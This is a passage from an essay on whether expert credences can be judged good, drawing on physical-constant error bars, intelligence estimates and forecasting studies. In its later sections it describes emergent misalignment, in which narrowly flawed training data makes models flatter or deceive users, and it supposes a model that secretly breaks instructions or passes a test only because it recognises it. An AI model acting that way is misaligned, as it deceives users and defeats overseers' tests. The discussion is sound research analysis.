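A constant of nature has a fixed value before physicists measure it, but they can't look it up the way someone marking a trivia test can look up the answers. They publish an estimate, state how far off they think it might be, and may wait decades for a better measurement to check it against.

### Error bars on the constants of physics

A measurement usually comes with an *error bar*. If physicists report the speed of light as 299,774 ± 6 kilometres per second, the 6 is normally one standard deviation, which means they think there is about a 68% chance that the true speed is within 6 kilometres per second of their estimate. They can calculate part of the error bar from the scatter of repeated readings. The rest is a judgment about *systematic errors*, which shift every reading in the same direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal them. An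 error bar is therefore much like the range someone gives for the length of the Nile, but it comes from experts who may have spent years on one question.

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old error bars with later, more precise measurements. They counted a new result as a surprise if it was more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, which should happen about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that the actual rate varied between about 10% and 40%. The 2% target is slightly too low, because the new measurement also has error. If its error bar is half as wide as the old one, a calibrated physicist should expect about 4% surprises. But the top of the range is not far from the 46% surprise rate of Alpert and Raiffa's business students, who had the same 2% target.

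*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, reprinted 2002) gives the example of Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron in 1912. His result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Physicists took 15 years to discover the error, which Millikan could not have found by repeating his own readings.

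### One constant through time

In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac traces measurements of the speed of light through the middle of the twentieth century. The last column of the table compares each result with the modern value, 299,792.458 km/s.

| Year | Result from | Speed (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
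| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

(Raymond Birge, a physicist who compiled recommended values of the constants, supplied the error for 1935 and recommended a small correction that the 1937 and 1940 figures include.)

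All four early results are too low, by between 16 and 22 km/s, although most don't look terrible individually and both of Anderson's are within two stated errors of the truth. Averaging measurements cancels some of their error if the errors are unrelated, and Birge relied on this to get his ±4. But these errors all went the same way, so averaging didn't remove them. Birge often stated "probable errors", which give a range meant to contain the truth half the time. If his ±4 was one of these, the modern value is closer to three standard deviations from his estimate than four. Even then, a calibrated physicist should miss by that much only about once in 200 times.

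In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from four different methods had agreed with one another about twice as well as their error bars implied they should. He blamed the way experimenters look for mistakes. An experimenter whose first result is far from the accepted value searches for faults in the apparatus, corrects them one by one, and stops looking once the result is close to that value. Physicists call this the *bandwagon effect*. Isaac points out that Birge may have helped to start this instance of it, since he had already proposed 299,776 ± 4 in 1934.

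The 1935 error bar could have been better even though nobody knew the right answer. Michelson's team took almost 3,000 readings, and Birge got his ±6 by keeping the good ones, which clustered tightly, and leaving out the bad ones. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3. With that as the error bar, the modern value would have been less than one and a half standard deviations away, which is not unusual.

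More research also made the recommended value for the speed of light worse for a time. In 1929 Birge recommended 299,796 ± 4 km/s, which is within one stated error of the true value. By the early 1940s he recommended a value more than four times as far away, with the same stated error. According to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), this drop led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing over time, so they doubted that there was a single fixed value.

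The correction came partly from people who were using the speed of light to measure distances by radar. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and Birge's value gave them distances that were consistently wrong. The discrepancies largely disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s instead. Carl Aslakson found a similar problem while adapting an American radar system for surveying, and used it to calculate a new value for the speed of light.

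### Thousands of measurements without an answer key

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from the effects of medicines to the masses of particles. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the pair's combined standard deviation. The table shows how often this ratio was more than two and how often it was more than five.

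| Measurements | More than 2 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, if errors follow a bell curve | 5% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Moderate disagreements were three to seven times as common as they should have been. Extreme ones were tens of thousands of times as common, so widening every error bar by the same factor would not fix the problem. An interval covering 95% of the differences would have to extend to 3.5 combined standard deviations in medical research and 9 in the comparisons between laboratories, instead of 2.

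Bailey's method compares measurements with each other, not with a true value. If two measurements differ by five combined standard deviations, at least one is almost certainly much further off than its error bar suggests, even if nobody knows which. Experts' credences can therefore look overconfident before anyone learns the answer. Close agreement is much weaker evidence that their credences are good, because experts can agree and all be wrong, as happened with measurements of the speed of light.

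In the comparisons between laboratories, organisers send the same sample to many laboratories, none of which knows the expected result or what the others found, so they can't adjust their results to match. These laboratories disagree the most. Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. So the figures for physics probably make its error bars look more reliable than they are.

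The results also differ by subject within the same institutions. Bailey picked out six national laboratories with long experience of such comparisons. They had far fewer extreme disagreements than usual when they measured physical standards, such as length and mass, but about as many as everyone else when they measured chemicals, such as the mercury in salmon.

An error bar also implies a forecast of what will happen when someone repeats the study. Bailey checked this for psychology, using a project that repeated 100 published experiments, 87 of which had original and repeated results he could compare. In 31% of those, the two results differed by more than two combined standard deviations, when about 5% should have. Journals select for striking results, so published effects tend to be too large, just as quiz writers tend to select questions with surprising answers. But two of the 87 pairs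 differed by more than five standard deviations, and Bailey calculates that selection can't explain those if the underlying errors follow a bell curve.

### Whether bin Laden was in the compound

In the spring of 2011, American intelligence officials had to estimate how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The answer was already settled, and the people inside the compound knew it. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the officials' estimates from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most people said about 80%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. A "Red Team", whose job was to argue against the evidence, said 30% or 40%.

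President Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". A week after the raid that killed bin Laden, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that the range should not have confused the president. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and you must choose between two identical-looking urns. One contains 40% red marbles and the other 80%. Your chance of winning is 60%, and you should bet exactly as you would on a single urn with 60% red marbles. By the same reasoning, a president who finds estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally plausible should act on their average, 69%. If some estimates are more believable, he should give them more weight. The Red Team's estimate should get less, because its members were told to be sceptical, and their figure may not have been anyone's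 actual credence.

Averaging makes sense only if the advisers have the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% credence that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knows both facts should be above 40%, and at 84% if the two pieces of evidence are independent. In the Abbottabad case, Morell said that everyone had the same intelligence and that they differed because of their past experience. The mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons had made him cautious.

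*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's claim that Obama settled on odds of about 50/50. It quotes Obama's later remark that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that a single number leaves something out, and suggest that analysts also say how far their estimate might move with more information. If a president can wait, it matters whether an analyst at 60% expects a clear photograph next week or has nothing more to look for.

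Bin Laden was there, so the estimates can be scored. The table also shows how they would have scored if he hadn't been.

| Estimate | Brier score, as it happened | Brier score, had he not been there |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader, 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Most advisers, 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average of four, 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Morell, 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Red Team, 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If a good credence is one close to the truth, the team leader's was the best. But bin Laden's presence is much weaker evidence about whose credence the intelligence supported. The intelligence could also have fitted a drug dealer or some other rich recluse, and the raid didn't change that. Some people thought the team leader had read too much into the evidence, and they could have been right even though bin Laden was there.

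The result is also weak evidence about whose judgment to trust next time. If you began with even odds between the team leader and Morell, as in the example of Ann and Ben, you should now be only 61% confident that the team leader has the better judgment. If, hypothetically, they had earlier given the same two probabilities to the claim that Iraq had the weapons, the two answers together would favour Morell by about 5 to 1. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that intelligence analysts rarely state probabilities in a form that can be scored, so a president has little record of this kind to consult.

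### Predicting which research idea works

Questions about AI research are closer in subject to alignment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked people and AI systems to predict the results of experiments from descriptions alone. Each question gave a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. They had to say which idea did better on most of a set of at least three tests. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers, so the answers already existed, but they removed a person's answer if that person had read about both ideas.

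The researchers recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each question. By majority vote, they got 22 of 45 questions right, or 48.9%, when tossing a coin would get 50%. The best specialists on each topic got 60%, but the researchers selected them after seeing their scores, so this figure probably overstates their ability.

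The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and connected to a search engine for papers. It got 29 of the 45 questions right, seven more than the experts. Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but luck alone commonly changes a score on 45 questions by three or four. The system's score of 77% on the full set of 1,585 questions is much more reliable, and it means the descriptions contain a good deal of information about which idea will win, whether or not people can use it.

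The specialists gave no probabilities, so we cannot draw a calibration curve. If they had been 80% confident on average, they would have been about 30 points overconfident, judged by their majority answers. They also shared few opinions, which is nearly the opposite of the physicists' problem with the speed of light. Each specialist agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

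The questions came from published papers, whose authors choose what to compare their ideas with and have a reason to publish the comparisons they win. A forecaster might therefore do well just by learning to recognise which idea the authors favour. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this worry by finding that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won. The system also got 63.6% right on a small set of unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fairly cheap models can learn the same skill and do at least as well as frontier models.

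### Predicting what training will do to a model

Training a model on data with one narrow flaw, such as bad advice in a single field, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could predict it before training. This case is closer than the others to the question of whether a training method produces aligned systems, though the forecasters were not people.

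Each question was about a model, a set of training data and a type of bad behaviour, such as flattering users or deceiving them. The forecaster gave a probability that the training would make that behaviour significantly more common, and by more than harmless training would. To get the answer, the researchers trained the model and gave it 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. They built over 5,000 forecasting questions this way and kept 426 for the final test. These used new training data and five models stronger than any the forecasting systems had learned from.

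About 22% of the predicted changes happened, so stating that base rate every time would have given a Brier score of 0.17. The best system scored 0.134, which suggests it could partly predict which training data would cause trouble. If you picked one change that happened and one that didn't, it would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 80% of the time.

Leading AI models did badly when asked directly for a probability. On a set where half the changes happened, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 48.8% of cases correctly and Claude Fable 5 classified 51.0%. Models forecasting the effects of training on themselves did worse than chance. The best system also used an AI model to read the training data, but asked it to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour, then converted those ratings into a probability with a formula fitted to the results of earlier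 training runs.

The 426 questions amount to fewer than 426 separate tests. They covered 16 types of behaviour, so a single training run could determine the answers to up to 16 questions, and the whole set could have come from as few as 27 runs. The forecasts of President Nixon's trips had a similar weakness.

The answers also depend on how well the multiple-choice test measures misalignment. When the researchers used the system's ratings to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually gave fewer misaligned answers on the test, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment depends on who or what judges the answers, the threshold, and the prompts. The rate can also rise just because training has made the model less capable. Two forecasters could therefore give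 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same training run and both score well, if they had different tests in mind.

Even with an agreed test, the result partly depends on luck. Training uses random numbers, for example to order the data, and researchers call the number that generates them the *seed*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce emergent misalignment in 12 openly available models, which succeeded consistently across seeds in only two. If a training method misaligns a model on 40% of seeds, a forecaster who doesn't know the seed can't expect a Brier score better than 0.24. Once someone fixes the seed, the data and the code, the result is much more like an uncomputed digit of π.

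Small details of the data matter as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first appeared to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. It then traces most of this effect to the length of the responses in the data, and the rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths were similar. Anyone who had scored forecasts against the first result would have scored them against a misleading answer. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

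### How near these cases come to alignment difficulty

| Case | Who chose the questions | How many | How soon the answer came | Role of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | Physicists, for their importance | A handful of constants, measured many times | Years or decades | None in the constant, some in each reading |
| Abbottabad | Nobody; events raised it | One | About two months | Almost none |
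| Wen and colleagues | Authors of papers, then the researchers | 45 for people, 1,585 for the AI system | It already existed | Some, in each experiment |
| Chen and colleagues | The researchers | 426 in the final test | As soon as they trained and tested the model | Considerable |

The two AI studies are closest in subject to alignment difficulty, but their experiments are short and repeatable, and their tests give the answers directly. Experts on alignment difficulty share methods and expectations and may wait years for a correction, as with measurements of a physical constant. People also have to act before they know the answer, as they did with the Abbottabad question.

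The constants are also the only one of these cases in which experts stated their own uncertainty about many facts that nobody knew. Their error bars were too narrow but still useful. Even Birge's notorious value for the speed of light was off by less than 0.006%. Physicists could be that close because they already had a good theory of light and several ways to measure it. Without these advantages, alignment researchers could have a similar surprise rate but far larger errors.

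## Whether calibration on trivia carries over to other questions

Claim (6) was that people's record on trivia shows how good their credences about alignment are likely to be. That can be true only if calibration carries over from one kind of question to another. The most direct way to find out is to train people on trivia and then test them on other kinds of questions.

### Training people to be calibrated

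In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. They then did somewhat better on several related tasks that involved giving probabilities, but no better on two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

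The speed of the improvement suggests that people learned something simple. Suppose a woman finds out after one session that her 90% answers are right 75% of the time, so she starts saying 75% instead. Ten more sessions will teach her little. But her correction fits only questions of that difficulty. If she still says 75% on an easier test, where 90% of those answers are right, she will be underconfident by 15 points.

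Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, describe a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues that produced this kind of overcorrection. People who thought they were doing well became underconfident after learning that they were doing badly. Pulford and Colman also object that the 1980 training study relied on 12 acquaintances of the experimenters, and they cite a later study in which four weeks of detailed statistical feedback produced no significant improvement. In their own experiment, 150 students answered 20 trivia questions, and telling some of them the right answer after each one made no significant difference either. Students with hard questions were 29% confident on average and got 21% right, while students with easy ones were 68% confident and got 79% right, so advice to be less sure would have improved the first group's calibration but worsened the second's.

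Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three or four hours and consists mostly of trivia quizzes with feedback. It also teaches people to imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why, and to compare a bet on their answer with a spin of a wheel that has the same chance of winning. If they would rather bet on their answer, they should raise their confidence, and if they prefer the wheel, they should lower it. (Heath and Tversky's trivia experiment gives a reason to doubt this exercise, because people there often preferred one of two such bets even at odds they considered equal.)

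Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of some large cities and, for others, judged which of two had the larger population. Their ranges were much too narrow at first, and the course improved them so much that it would have looked like a great success if only ranges had been tested. But the analysts were already underconfident on the two-choice questions, and the course made them more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that it mainly made people less confident, rather than teaching them to recognise when they were likely to be right.

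The analysts who improved most on one task were also no more likely than the rest to improve on the other. The correlation between the two improvements was −0.06 by one measure and −0.10 by another. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each test had only 20 questions of each kind, and luck alone commonly moves a score on that many questions by about nine points. A modest link could easily have gone unnoticed, though a strong one is less likely to have been missed. Both tasks were about city populations, so they were much more alike than trivia and alignment are.

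Douglas Hubbard, whose company sells the course, has reported more encouraging results. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at a technology research firm and then asked them 20 questions about what would happen in their industry, such as whether Intel would release a particular chip by June. Their calibration was close to ideal, while 16 untrained clients of the firm were very overconfident. But Hubbard didn't assign people to the training at random, so the analysts may have differed from the clients in other ways. Everyone also answered the same 20 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have changed the result for a whole group.

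Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, also commissioned a calibration game for its staff after one of its researchers took a short version of Hubbard's course. Two other participants in the course were grossly overconfident at first but perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions. This shows that people can quickly become better calibrated on the course's own questions. But a funder needs to know whether about 70% of the grants it considers 70% likely to succeed do succeed, which a quiz score doesn't measure.

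Training seems to help more reliably when it teaches methods for the questions people will face. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited forecasters for the intelligence agency's tournament, taught people to compare an event with similar past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, forecasters with this training were 6% to 11% more accurate each year than those without it.

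### The same people on different questions

Even if training doesn't carry over, some people might already be better calibrated than others on every kind of question. Ronis and Yates could check this because the same people gave probabilities for trivia and for basketball games. People who were more confident than others about trivia also tended to be more confident about basketball. But the other components of good judgment were only weakly consistent, so someone's skill on trivia didn't predict much about their skill on basketball.

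Stable confidence can be mistaken for stable calibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carol is about 85% confident whatever the subject and Dan is about 70% confident. On a quiz where both get 70% right, Dan looks perfectly calibrated and Carol looks overconfident by 15 points. On an easier quiz where both get 85% right, Carol looks perfectly calibrated and Dan looks underconfident. We can tell from the first quiz that Carol is more confident than Dan, but we can't tell which of them will be better calibrated on the next subject unless we know how often they will be right about it.

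Forecasting accuracy is much more consistent. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 people who could answer up to 199 questions over two years of the tournament. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also describes forecasting skill as a stable trait. So skill at judging uncertainty can carry over from one political question to another, such as from a Greek debt downgrade to a North Korean nuclear test.

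Mellers and colleagues also gave their forecasters true-or-false tests of current affairs, with statements such as "The GINI coefficient measures the rate of economic expansion". The tests resembled trivia, but the researchers scored them by the share of correct answers, which measures knowledge rather than calibration. People with better scores made better forecasts, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.20. The tests were fairly noisy, and correcting for that would raise both figures to about 0.25. All the forecasters were graduates, so the link might be stronger in the general population. But the tests covered the same subject as the forecasts, which should have made them better predictors than a quiz on unrelated trivia.

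Mark Himmelstein and others at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a more ambitious, hour-long test that includes puzzles and some real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. In an earlier version, the puzzles alone accounted for about 40% of the variation, according to a newsletter article also called *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a former participant in the Good Judgment Project. Those puzzles tested skills such as continuing a pattern and revising a probability after getting new information.

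The table compares these measures. The last column is a rough calculation for two people, one scoring a standard deviation above average on the test and the other a standard deviation below, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Test | Correlation with forecasting accuracy | Chance that the higher scorer is the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 56% |
| Knowledge of current affairs | 0.18–0.20 | 61% |
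| Reasoning about visual patterns | 0.23 | 63% |
| Puzzles in the proficiency test | about 0.63 | 88% |
| Whole proficiency test | about 0.87 | 99% |

The studies used different people and methods, so the rows can be compared only roughly. Still, the more a test resembles forecasting, the better it predicts forecasting skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews over 40 measures and reaches a similar conclusion. It lists five types of measure roughly by how well they predict skill, with past accuracy first and measures of expertise, including knowledge tests, last. It notes that knowledge tests can also measure calibration if people state their confidence. Roger Cooke's "classical method" uses such tests to weight each expert's judgments, but the test questions usually come from the experts' own field.

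In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether *superforecasters*, the top 2% of people in each year of the tournament, also did well on laboratory tasks. One task was a well-known problem about the chance that a woman with a positive breast scan has cancer. Suppose 1% of women who go for routine screening at age 40 have breast cancer, and the scan comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will get a positive result, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on such problems, and were at least as consistent in interpreting words like "likely".

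This is some evidence for a general skill at reasoning about probabilities. But superforecasters also score higher than other forecasters on intelligence tests, which could explain much of their success on the laboratory tasks. And solving a problem that supplies all the probabilities is different from knowing how far to trust your own memory, which is what a trivia test measures.

### Bridge players and psychologists

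In a 1987 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, bridge players estimated the probability that a pair would win the number of tricks it had promised to win. Players find out within minutes whether the pair has succeeded. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. But in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on questions in their own field than on general knowledge, so expertise alone doesn't make people well calibrated.

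Keren explained results like these by distinguishing related from unrelated items. Bridge hands are related because each one is another example of the same kind of problem. A player who has seen hundreds of similar hands knows roughly how often they succeed and can use that frequency as a probability. Questions on a trivia test are mostly unrelated. Learning that absinthe is a liqueur doesn't help anyone judge whether potatoes came from Ireland or Bolivia. Only a general lesson carries over, such as "I am too sure of myself". Questions about psychology are also unrelated in this sense, even though they share a subject.

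Experts also need feedback on their judgments to become well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel point out that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players all get it promptly, and all are very well calibrated. Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists this way. When they had been 40% confident of finding oil, drilling produced it less than 20% of the time. The company gave them files on old sites with the results removed, asked for probabilities, and then told them what the drilling had found. After the training, about three in ten of their 30% predictions came true. The old sites had already been drilled, so the geologists became better at forecasting by practising on settled facts.

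The practice worked because the old and new sites posed the same kind of problem. Such calibration doesn't seem to generalise easily from one task to another. Kelly and Mandel cite two studies from 1985, one by Keren, as evidence of this. Intelligence analysts, for example, gave ranges that were too narrow in the city test, but an earlier study of more than 2,000 forecasts by analysts found that they were underconfident, especially when they were likely to have to answer for their mistakes.

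### A tournament about existential risk

The closest test of whether a good record helps with questions about AI risk used forecasts instead of trivia. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI in the long run. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much.

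By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate, so their short-term records give outsiders little reason to trust one group more than the other on long-term questions. Among individuals, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

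This test had limited statistical power. According to the newsletter article on forecasting tests, telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes around 100 questions, and this comparison had 38. Many of the 38 were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and individual forecasters did no better on average than a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change.

A good record could still be useful if accuracy had no correlation with the size of people's estimates. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk, and the accurate forecasters all say 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and half say 9%. The correlation would be zero, even though the accurate forecasters had better credences. It would be worth checking whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do. If they don't, it is hard to see how an outsider could use their records to choose a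 number.

The experts did better on the tournament's AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. In every case, progress was faster than most people expected.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
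| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four questions are closely related, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have done badly on all four. If they were unrelated, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' judgment. As it is, the strength of the evidence is probably much closer to that of a single question.

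On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Similarly, Carol and Dan's general levels of confidence helped on one quiz and hurt on another.

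### When a trivia record would be evidence

A trivia record is evidence about someone's credence on an unrelated question if people with better trivia records tend to have better credences on questions of that kind. For that to be so, the record has to reflect more than luck, which takes hundreds of questions for an individual, and more than a habit of giving high or low numbers. A good discrimination score would be more reassuring than good calibration, because no one can get it just by lowering all their credences. But discrimination depends on knowledge, and someone who can tell their knowledge of geography from their guesses may not be able to do so in a subject they have never studied.

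The new question also has to be hard in a similar way. If the trivia answers a woman is 90% sure of are right 75% of the time, her 90% should be read as 75% on another subject only if her feeling of confidence is about as misleading there. On trivia, that feeling comes mostly from how easily an answer comes to mind. On a question that nobody can look up, it may come from how persuasive she finds an argument, and she could be worse at judging arguments than at judging her memory.

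Researchers could measure how much carries over by giving a large group of people a long trivia test and a long set of questions on another subject, then comparing their scores. Questions about what a training run will do to a model would work well, because the answers arrive quickly. Until such a study exists, the correlation of about 0.2 between knowledge of current affairs and political forecasting is a reasonable starting guess, though probably too high for a subject as far from trivia as alignment. With a correlation of 0.2, someone who learns that one of two people is far better at trivia should be only about 60% confident that the same person is the better judge of the other subject.

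## How the alignment question differs from a trivia question

The alignment question differs from a trivia question in kind as well as in subject. People haven't agreed on exactly what the question means, its answer may depend on things that haven't happened yet, and nobody has the answer key. Differences like these could mean that a credence about alignment can't be good or bad at all, which would defeat claim (5). Or they could just keep us from learning whether it is good or bad, as a fire that destroys a stack of ungraded tests keeps us from learning how the students did.

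### What the statement means

Someone who puts 0.7 on "alignment is hard" may mean that today's methods will fail, or that success will take decades of work. Two people who expect the same future could give this sentence credences of 0.9 and 0.2. Until people agree on what would make the sentence true, neither credence can be accurate or inaccurate, so the doubter is right in this case.

But this is a fault in the sentence, and a narrower one can fix most of it. For example:

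> If a developer trains model M by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with this code, this data and this random seed, the resulting model will secretly break its instructions in fewer than 20 of these 2,000 test tasks.

(In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.)

This version still has vague parts. If the model skips a safety check and mentions it only in a long log file that nobody reads, judges could disagree about whether that was secret, and it isn't specified who the judges are. The limit of 20 is arbitrary. Passing the test is also not the same as being aligned, since a model might behave well only because it recognises the test, or fail because it misunderstood the instructions.

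The vagueness often won't matter. If the model secretly breaks its instructions in 700 to 900 tasks, depending on how "secretly" is read, the statement is false on every reading, and a credence of 0.9 in it was bad. If the count ranges from 15 to 25 depending on the reading, the statement is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and it would be better to ask about each reading separately. Trivia questions can have a milder form of the same problem. For example, the length of the Nile depends on which stream counts as its source.

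Question writers sometimes name a person to judge whether a vague term applies. One question in the existential-risk tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question should get a clear answer, but a forecaster who is right about AI could still mispredict what Bostrom will say.

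The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* shows how hard it is to write such questions about alignment. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on human extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. One is whether, by 2070, there will be no AI system that has general abilities, does well on alignment tests and is aligned in experts' opinion. The answer will be yes if alignment proves impossible, but also if nobody builds a system with general abilities. Another question would be settled by more credences, since it counts alignment as difficult if, in 2070, the typical leader of an alignment organisation puts the risk of catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10%.

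### What is already settled

Premise (4) was that it is a settled fact whether a given training method yields aligned systems. The obvious objection is that the answer depends on what people will invent, how hard they try and how lucky they are. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the exact claim.

| Claim | Is the answer fixed now? |
|---|---|
| This finished model would pass the 2,000-task test | Yes, once someone specifies every setting of the test |
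| This code, data and seed would produce a model that passes | Yes, if the computers always give the same output for the same input |
| This method would produce a passing model on at least 90% of seeds | Yes, on the same condition |
| This method would work on far more capable models | Not until someone says which models |
| The next model that a developer trains this way will pass | No, because the developer can still change the details |
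| Developers will find a reliable method before they need it | No |

Computers don't quite meet the condition in the second and third rows. Large training runs use thousands of chips in parallel, and small differences in timing can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. If the same seed would succeed in only 40% of runs, the best credence anyone can have before the run is about 0.4.

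So premise (4) is true of detailed claims about existing methods and false of many of the claims people care about most. The exceptions don't help the doubter much, because they are claims about the future and the doubter's complaint was only about settled facts. Someone who accepts a 17% chance of an impeachment has no reason to reject a 17% chance that developers will find a reliable method in time.

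Conditional claims about things that never happen are harder to classify. Suppose a developer considers using a training method that produces an aligned model on 40% of seeds, but decides against it. There may be no fact about which seed the developer would have used, just as there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. If there is no fact about the seed, a credence that the model would have been aligned has no truth value of 1 or 0 to be close to. We can still compare the credence with the 40%, and by that standard 0.4 is better than 0.9.

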